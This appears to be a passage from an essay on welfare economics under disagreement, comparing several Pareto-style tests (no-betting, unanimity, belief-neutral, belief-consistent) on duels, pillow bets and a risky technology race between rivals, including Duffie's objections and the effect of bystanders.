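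If the French range ran only from 10 to 30 percent, the two ranges would not overlap, and the Commission could respect every agreement only by giving one government no weight. Two rivals who each have a single, definite estimate are in the same position whenever their estimates differ. The earlier argument about Alice and Bob applies separately to every set of probabilities that society considers plausible, and each set must match the belief of everyone who has any weight. So allowing society a range of probabilities does not help when two rivals are both sure that they are ahead, because respecting every agreement would still make one of them a dictator.

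Other ways of loosening the requirements have faced similar difficulties. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) reports that Zuber, in an earlier paper, weakened the consistency rules for society's choices and still found it difficult to respect everyone's preferences. The 2025 paper adds a theorem for societies that can take their members' beliefs into account more flexibly, and concludes that respecting unanimity without ignoring some people remains difficult. Any rule that respected unanimity and ignored no one would also have to favour a race whenever two overconfident rivals did, even if no shared belief about the odds would make both of them want it.

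## Which tests separate sound agreement from spurious agreement?

Requiring everyone to hold the same beliefs would be the simplest way to screen out spurious agreement, but it would also rule out many sensible deals. Gilboa and colleagues describe Agnes, an entrepreneur whose company needs an investment of $1 million and will be worth $10 million if it succeeds. She puts its chance of success at 90 percent but doesn't want to risk her own savings. Barry, an investor, puts the chance at 30 percent but will provide the money in return for half the profit. He stands to gain $4.5 million or lose $1 million, so the deal suits him at any chance of success above about 18 percent. Agnes can only gain from it. Both would therefore still want the deal if they agreed that the chance was 30 percent, or that it was 90 percent.

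Economists have therefore looked for tests that let deals like this one through and stop bets and duels.

### Four tests

To pass the no-betting Pareto test of Gilboa and colleagues, an option must meet two conditions. Everyone involved must strictly prefer it given their own beliefs, and there must be at least one probability distribution that would lead them all to strictly prefer the option if they shared it. A person is involved if the option makes a difference to them in any state, including states they consider impossible. Nobody has to actually believe the shared distribution, and an onlooker can use the weights test to check whether such a distribution exists.

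The unanimity test of Gayer and colleagues is stricter. It requires everyone to gain according to each person's beliefs, so for two rivals it means checking both sides' payoffs under both sides' beliefs. Gayer and colleagues imagine a father whose daughter Ann is about to bet against Bill. He tells her that if her beliefs are right, Bill is making a mistake and she is taking advantage of it.

They separate the two tests with another entrepreneur, Ada, who has no money to invest but would have to work 16 hours a day for three years, an effort equivalent to losing $2 million. She puts the chance of success at 90 percent, so she expects to gain 0.9 × 4.5 − 2, or $2.05 million. Her investor, Babbage, puts it at 30 percent. By his estimate, he would still gain on average, but Ada would lose $650,000. The deal passes the no-betting test because both would gain on average if Ada's estimate were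 right. It fails the unanimity test because Babbage thinks she is making a mistake.

Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, assume that the onlooker knows somebody's belief is distorted but can't tell whose. Their main example is a bet between two economists, Joe and Bob, about a pillow. Joe is 90 percent sure that the filling is natural, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it isn't. To settle it, they have to cut the pillow open. The loser will pay the winner $100, and the winner will spend $50 replacing the pillow. Each expects to make $35, but whoever is right, together they will be $50 worse off.

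Under the belief-neutral criterion, the onlooker treats as reasonable every weighted average of the people's beliefs that fits any overall statistics everyone accepts. He reaches a verdict only if it holds under all of these beliefs. One version adds up people's utilities, using weights the onlooker has to choose. An option is inferior to another if its expected total is lower under every reasonable belief.

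The other version needs no such weights. It counts an outcome as inefficient if, under every reasonable belief, some alternative would make at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Under Joe's belief, the bet is worth $35 to him and costs Bob $85, so both would do better if Bob simply gave Joe $80 and they left the pillow alone. Under Bob's belief, both would do better if Joe made the gift to Bob instead. The alternative can therefore change with the belief, and there need not be one that both Joe and Bob want.

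Sometimes the criterion is inconclusive. If Bob is 90 percent sure that the pillow is poisonous, and destroying a poisonous pillow is worth $100 to the public, the bet has a positive total value under Bob's belief but a negative one under Joe's.

Qu (2017), in *Belief-Consistent-Pareto Dominance*, changes the pillow story differently. Alice and Bob agree that the pillow has a 10 percent chance of being a valuable goose-down edition, in which case each will make $30. Otherwise one of them will gain $10 and the other will lose $100, depending on whether the filling is feather or polyester. Each thinks there is an 80 percent chance of being the one who gains, so each expects to make $1. The bet passes the no-betting test because both would still want it if they both put the chances at 70 percent for goose down, 20 percent for feather and 10 percent for polyester.

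Qu objects that this shared belief contradicts the one thing Alice and Bob agree on. Qu's belief-consistent Pareto test requires that everyone prefer the option and that the shared belief supporting it keep every probability they all accept. With the chance of goose down kept at 10 percent, the pair will lose $75 between them on average, so no permitted belief can justify the bet.

Any option that passes the unanimity test also passes Qu's test, because each person's own belief keeps the agreed probabilities and can serve as the shared belief. Any option that passes Qu's test also passes the no-betting test.

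### Three cases

The table applies the no-betting, unanimity and belief-neutral tests to the duel and to two versions of the worked race. The belief-neutral test used here is the version that adds up utilities and gives both sides equal weight.

| Case | No-betting | Unanimity | Belief-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duel, each man 90% sure of winning | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Race, 5% risk, each side puts its own chance at 80% | Passes | Fails | Fails |
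| Race, 2% risk, each side puts its own chance at 55% | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The duel fails everything because the two men's payoffs add up to −4 whoever wins.

The race at a 5 percent risk passes the no-betting test because both sides would want it, each expecting 4, if they thought disaster was impossible and the odds of winning were even. It fails the unanimity test because the side that expects 2.22 for itself also expects its rival to get −4.62. It fails both the belief-neutral test and Qu's test because both sides put the risk at 5 percent, so the risk is 5 percent under every average of their beliefs and the total is always −2.4.

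Brunnermeier and colleagues describe conflicts like this one as a kind of externality, meaning a harm that one person's choice imposes on another. In the race at a 5 percent risk, each side believes that it is harming its rival by more than it gains, although the rival doesn't see it that way. (One of the three economists disagrees with using the word so broadly.)

In the race at a 2 percent risk, each side expects about 2.51 for itself and 1.33 for its rival. Their estimates of their own chances add up to 110 percent, so at least one is wrong. But the error doesn't affect the decision, because both sides would gain whichever of them was right.

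The unanimity and belief-neutral tests can also give different results. If the risk is 2 percent but each side puts its own chance of winning at 80 percent, the total is still 3.84 under either belief, so the race passes the belief-neutral test. But each side expects its rival to lose about 1.6, so the race fails the unanimity test. At this risk, a side needs about a 34 percent chance of winning to gain, so the race fails the unanimity test whenever either side puts its own chance above about 66 percent. The belief-neutral test lets one side's gain make up for the other's loss. That seems reasonable if the winner will compensate the loser, but rivals in a race rarely promise to do so.

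If the rivals disagree about the risk, the belief-neutral test may be inconclusive. Suppose one side puts the risk at 3 percent and the other at 5 percent, and each still puts its own chance of winning at 80 percent. The total is 1.76 under the first side's belief and −2.4 under the second's.

### A shared belief that nobody holds

The belief that lets the 5 percent race pass the no-betting test contradicts what both rivals believe, since each is sure there is some risk of disaster and each thinks it is well ahead. Passing the test therefore shows that two sides with these payoffs could have agreed to race without conflicting beliefs, but not that these two did.

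Gilboa and colleagues make this more precise with a theorem about options that pay in money. An agreement fails their shared-belief condition exactly when a bookmaker could exploit it knowing only the payoffs and that everyone agreed. He could design a bet that would attract at least some of the people even if they started with no risk.

In the duel, any man who wants to fight must put his chance of winning above 83 percent, so a bookmaker could sell each man an 80-cent ticket that pays $1 if he wins. The bookmaker would collect $1.60 and pay out $1.

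He couldn't do this with the race in the worked example if he knew only that both sides wanted to race. A side that thought disaster was impossible would race even if it gave itself only a 17 percent chance of winning, so the two sides might not disagree about anything. But if he also learned that both put the risk of disaster at 5 percent, he would know that each put its own chance of winning above 60 percent. He could then sell each side a 60-cent ticket that pays a dollar if that side wins and is refunded in a disaster. He would make 20 cents if either side won.

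The freedom to use any shared belief also creates a problem when rivals proceed in stages. Gayer and colleagues prove that two steps can each pass the no-betting test even though the two together fail. Suppose that in the first step only the first duellist takes on his gamble, and he gives the second man 0.1 whatever happens. The first man gets 0.9 if he is the better shot and −5.1 if he isn't. Both men like this step, and both would still like it if they agreed that the first man was very likely the better shot. In the second step, the second man takes on his own gamble and gives the 0.1 back. Both like this step too, and a shared belief that the second man is the better shot would support it. Together the two steps produce the same payoffs as the duel.

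An onlooker should therefore compare where rivals will end up with where they started, because each stage of an escalation may look harmless compared with the one before. The unanimity test doesn't have this problem, because if everyone gains from each of two steps under every person's belief, everyone gains from the two together. Gayer and colleagues also show that a series of no-betting steps can't add up to a pure bet if each step only redistributes a fixed amount of wealth, but the total isn't fixed in a dangerous race.

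One remedy for the 5 percent race is to accept only shared beliefs that are averages of the rivals' own. Gilboa and colleagues give an example in which this requirement seems too strict. Amy and Bruce are considering a deal whose payoffs differ across three states.

| State | Amy's probability | Bruce's probability | Amy's gain | Bruce's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 30% | 32.5% | 0 | 1 |
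| 3 | 30% | 37.5% | −1 | 0 |

Amy and Bruce both want the deal. A shared belief that supports it must make state 2 more likely than state 1, and state 1 more likely than state 3. No average of their beliefs does this, because both consider state 3 at least as likely as state 2. But the deal is supported by a belief that gives states 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 32.5, 37.5 and 30 percent, and this belief is closer to each of theirs than theirs are to each other. If Amy and Bruce are both unsure of their estimates, an onlooker seems to have little reason to rule it out.

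Qu's remedy keeps only the probabilities on which people agree, so a slight disagreement can change its result. It stops the race when both sides put the risk at 5 percent. If one side raised its estimate to 5.1 percent, the shared belief could set the risk to zero, and the race would pass. It would be strange to approve a race because one side had become slightly more worried about it. Requiring the shared estimate to lie between the two sides' estimates would fix this example, but the case of Amy and Bruce is a reason not to make such a rule too rigid.

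### Who decides which beliefs are plausible?

If the onlooker limits the no-betting test to plausible beliefs, the worked race passes only if the lowest plausible risk of disaster is below about 3.8 percent. Whoever sets that lowest figure therefore decides whether the race passes. The rivals know the most about their own technology, but they have an obvious interest in setting the figure low.

Gilboa and colleagues imagine a regulator who asks the parties to a large financial deal to justify it. The parties have to list the possible states, what each of them has now and what each will get, and then name a single belief under which none of them loses. They don't have to say what they believe, and the regulator sets the utility functions, for example by requiring a pension fund to be more cautious than a hedge fund. Applying this procedure to a race would at least reveal the assumptions behind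 it. Two governments that could justify their race only if the risk of disaster were below 3.8 percent would have to defend that figure in public, possibly against their own scientists.

Accepted statistics can also narrow the range of reasonable beliefs. Brunnermeier and colleagues discuss drivers who all know the average accident rate, but each driver expects accidents to happen to somebody else. None of them wears a seat belt, although each can see that the average driver ought to. Any reasonable belief has to match the known average, so an onlooker can support a seat-belt law without knowing which drivers are wrong about themselves. Laboratories might hold similar beliefs about safety failures, but new technologies seldom have an accident record that everybody accepts.

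Danan and colleagues study societies whose members consider several probabilities plausible. They propose that society should respect unanimous preferences between options when everyone has the same tastes over the possible outcomes. They prove that society may then use only weighted averages of probabilities that its members consider plausible. In their climate example, the European Commission may use any probability from 10 to 60 percent, the full span of the French and British ranges, even if the two ranges don't overlap.

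This still allows the Commission to pick one end of the range and ignore the rest. Kurata and Nakamura show why this is a problem. Suppose Ann and Bob would both get 30 from a reform in one state and −70 in the other, so the reform is justified only if the favourable state has a probability of at least 70 percent. Ann considers anything from 60 to 80 percent plausible, and Bob considers anything from 20 to 30 percent plausible. Neither can say that the reform is at least as good as the status quo, but a society that used only Ann's most optimistic figure, 80 percent, would adopt it.

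Kurata and Nakamura therefore add a second condition. If people have the same tastes over the outcomes and none of them can say that one option is at least as good as another, society shouldn't say so either. They prove that society must then consider a wider set of beliefs. Whichever plausible belief we pick from each person, society's set must include at least one weighted average of the beliefs we picked. For example, if we pick 60 percent for Ann and 30 percent for Bob, the set must include some figure between 30 and 60 percent.

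Suppose two laboratories in the worked race agree that the odds of winning are even. One considers a risk of disaster between 1 and 5 percent plausible, and the other considers 4 to 8 percent plausible. Under the two conditions, society's range has to include 4 to 5 percent, which both laboratories accept, and can't extend outside 1 to 8 percent. If society uses only 4 to 5 percent, the race is worse than a mutual pause at every figure. If it uses the full range, the race is better at some figures and worse at others. So society can't conclude that the race is better, whichever permitted range it uses.

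These conditions apply only when people's tastes agree. For other cases, Kurata and Nakamura extend an idea from Billot and Qu, in which people imagine exchanging beliefs. If everyone finds one option at least as good as another under every belief that anybody considers plausible, society should too. This is close to the unanimity test, but it allows each person to hold a range of beliefs.

Suppose both sides agree that the risk is 2 percent, and each considers anything from 50 to 60 percent plausible for its own chance of winning. The lowest chance that anyone gives either side is then 40 percent, which is above the 34 percent a side needs, so the race passes the test. If both ranges ran up to 70 percent, the lowest chance would be 30 percent and the race would fail.

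Kurata and Nakamura prove that respecting this kind of agreement puts the same limits on society's beliefs as the rule of Danan and colleagues does. Neither approach settles which beliefs people may call plausible, so a side that refuses to consider any risk above 1 percent can still lower society's range.

### Duffie's objections

Duffie, a finance professor at Stanford, is one of the main critics of using tests like these in policy. His paper *Challenges to a Policy Treatment of Speculative Trading* (2014) responds to proposals that regulators restrict trade based purely on differences in beliefs.

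He begins with two investors who know they are trading only because they disagree, and whose trade harms nobody else. He sees no good reason to stop them, and finds the Pareto principle more persuasive than the rules that reject such trades. He also considers an investor who thinks a market is in a bubble, while most of the people who trade with her disagree. He doubts that society should prevent people from acting on unpopular expectations.

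An onlooker can discount an agreement without banning it, but the case for a ban is stronger when people act on behalf of others. Gilboa and colleagues say they would be troubled by a pension fund that offered its members half the market's return and justified this by its own unusually optimistic beliefs. A government that enters a dangerous race also risks what belongs to other people, many of whom may not share its confidence.

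Duffie's next objection is that choices can't separate beliefs from tastes. A duellist who puts his chance of winning at 90 percent, and values winning at 1 and losing at −5, expects a utility of 0.4 from the duel. Another man might think the odds are even but value winning at 1.8 and losing at −1. He also expects 0.4. We can turn the first man's utilities for any option into the second man's by multiplying them by 1.8 in the state where he would win and by 0.2 in the state where he would lose, so the two men will always make the same choices. But if both duellists are like the second man, they don't disagree about anything, and the duel passes every test.

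This is a serious problem for an onlooker who knows only what people choose. But he can also ask them for forecasts and compare past ones with what happened. Brunnermeier and colleagues suggest asking the bettors whether they are betting for fun or because each expects to win. But rivals who know about the test may not answer honestly. A government that wants its race to pass the test could claim that it values victory enormously, so its stated payoffs need checking as much as its stated probabilities.

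Duffie adds that some people's preferences almost fit the standard split into probabilities and utilities, and asks why policy should treat them very differently from people whose preferences fit it exactly. One answer is to treat the tests as a matter of degree. If the rivals agree on a 5 percent risk, their payoffs add up to −2.4 under any shared belief about who will win. At 4 percent the total is only −0.32, so an onlooker has much less reason to object.

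Finally, Duffie objects that regulators probably couldn't stop the speculation without also stopping trades they want to protect. A trader who is unusually optimistic about an asset may behave exactly like one with ordinary beliefs who is using the asset to offset a risk she already has. A dealer who buys from a worried client usually doesn't share the client's worries, but markets need such dealers. On an anonymous exchange, where an algorithm matches many buyers with many sellers, it may be impossible to tell who is betting against whom.

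Some of these difficulties are smaller in a race between a few known rivals. A government might make the equivalent of the trader's excuse, claiming that it is racing only to protect itself in case its rival does. An onlooker can then ask whether the government would accept a mutual pause that its rival was certain to keep.

*Regulation based on differences in beliefs* supports the sceptics with a theorem about a regulator who meets three conditions:

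- The regulator doesn't object to trades between people with identical beliefs.
- If the regulator doesn't object to several unrelated trades of this kind, it doesn't object to all of them together.
- If the regulator doesn't object to two unrelated trades together, it doesn't object to either of them alone.

The only policy that meets all three is to allow every trade.

The no-betting test can reject sound deals when it judges them together. Suppose one pair of investors agree that next summer will be wet and put money into umbrellas, while another pair agree that it will be dry and put money into sun hats. Each venture is sound on its own, but no single belief makes both worthwhile, so they fail the test as a package. A regulator can avoid this by judging each venture separately, as long as it can tell where one deal ends and the next begins. That may be very hard in a financial market,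 but it is easier in a race, where the rivals are in the same contest.

### When both sides make the same mistake

In the race where both sides put the risk at 2 percent, both could be wrong, and none of the four tests would reveal it. The unanimity and belief-neutral tests use only the rivals' own beliefs and averages of them, all of which put the risk at 2 percent. Qu's test holds the figure fixed because both sides accept it. The no-betting test allows other beliefs, but only to find one that supports the race, so the possibility that everyone is wrong can count for an option but never against it.

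Qu argues that society should accept probabilities everyone agrees on unless it has better information, because people usually justify intervention by pointing to conflicting beliefs. This is reasonable if the rivals reached their estimates independently. But two laboratories may both have taken their 2 percent estimate from the same safety tests or published research, in which case their agreement is little better than a single estimate.

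A modest doubt about the shared source can change the verdict. Suppose an onlooker thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the method behind the estimate is sound and the risk is 2 percent, and a 20 percent chance that the method missed something and the risk is 12 percent. The average risk is then 4 percent, and the rivals' payoffs add up to −0.32 instead of 3.84.

An onlooker could guard against shared errors by requiring the race to be worthwhile under every plausible belief, including beliefs that neither side holds. The race in the worked example would then pass only if no plausible estimate of the risk was above 3.8 percent. This test is much harder to pass, and people who always applied it would reject many good projects because of remote dangers. It seems easier to defend when the possible loss is disastrous and irreversible.

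### People outside the agreement

The tests count only the people whom the onlooker includes. Suppose the race at a 2 percent risk also affects bystanders, each of whom gains 1 from the new technology if there is no disaster and loses 100 if there is one. Each bystander then expects

0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 100 = −1.02.

The two rivals together expect to gain 3.84. Three bystanders would lose 3.06 between them and four would lose 4.08, so four bystanders are enough to outweigh the rivals if everyone is weighted equally.

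If the onlooker includes only the rivals, the race passes every test, however many bystanders there are. But under the definition of Gilboa and colleagues, the bystanders are involved because the race affects them in every state. If the onlooker includes them and they also put the risk at 2 percent, even one bystander makes the race fail the no-betting and unanimity tests, since everyone involved has to prefer it. One bystander also makes it fail Qu's test.

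The result of the belief-neutral test depends on the number of bystanders. With three, the total is positive at 0.78, so the race passes. The rivals could pay each bystander 1.02 in advance and still be better off, but the test doesn't require them to. With four, no such payment could satisfy everyone.

The more bystanders there are, the more their interests determine the total. With no bystanders, the race's total is positive at any risk below about 3.8 percent. With four, the limit is just under 2 percent, and with a hundred it is about 1.05 percent. With millions, it is very close to the risk at which a bystander breaks even, which is 1/101, or 0.99 percent. So for a technology that could harm a whole population, the rivals' own stakes hardly affect the total unless they are far larger than anyone else's.

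Duffie's defence of willing traders doesn't cover this case. He sets aside harm to third parties, such as when speculation makes a major financial firm more likely to fail, and calls such harm clearly relevant to policy.

Bystanders might also agree to a race because they underestimate the danger. Suppose four bystanders put the risk at 0.5 percent, perhaps because the rivals have reassured them, while the rivals still put it at 2 percent. Each bystander now expects to gain about 0.5, so everyone wants the race. The race passes the no-betting test because everyone would gain if the risk were 0.5 percent and the odds of winning were even. It also passes Qu's test because the bystanders and the rivals no longer agree on the risk. The belief-neutral test is inconclusive because the total is positive under the bystanders' belief and negative under the rivals'.

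Of the four tests, only the unanimity test rejects this race, because the rivals' own estimate implies that the bystanders will lose. To apply it, one must know the rivals' real beliefs about the risk, and rivals who have reassured the public have a strong reason not to disclose them.
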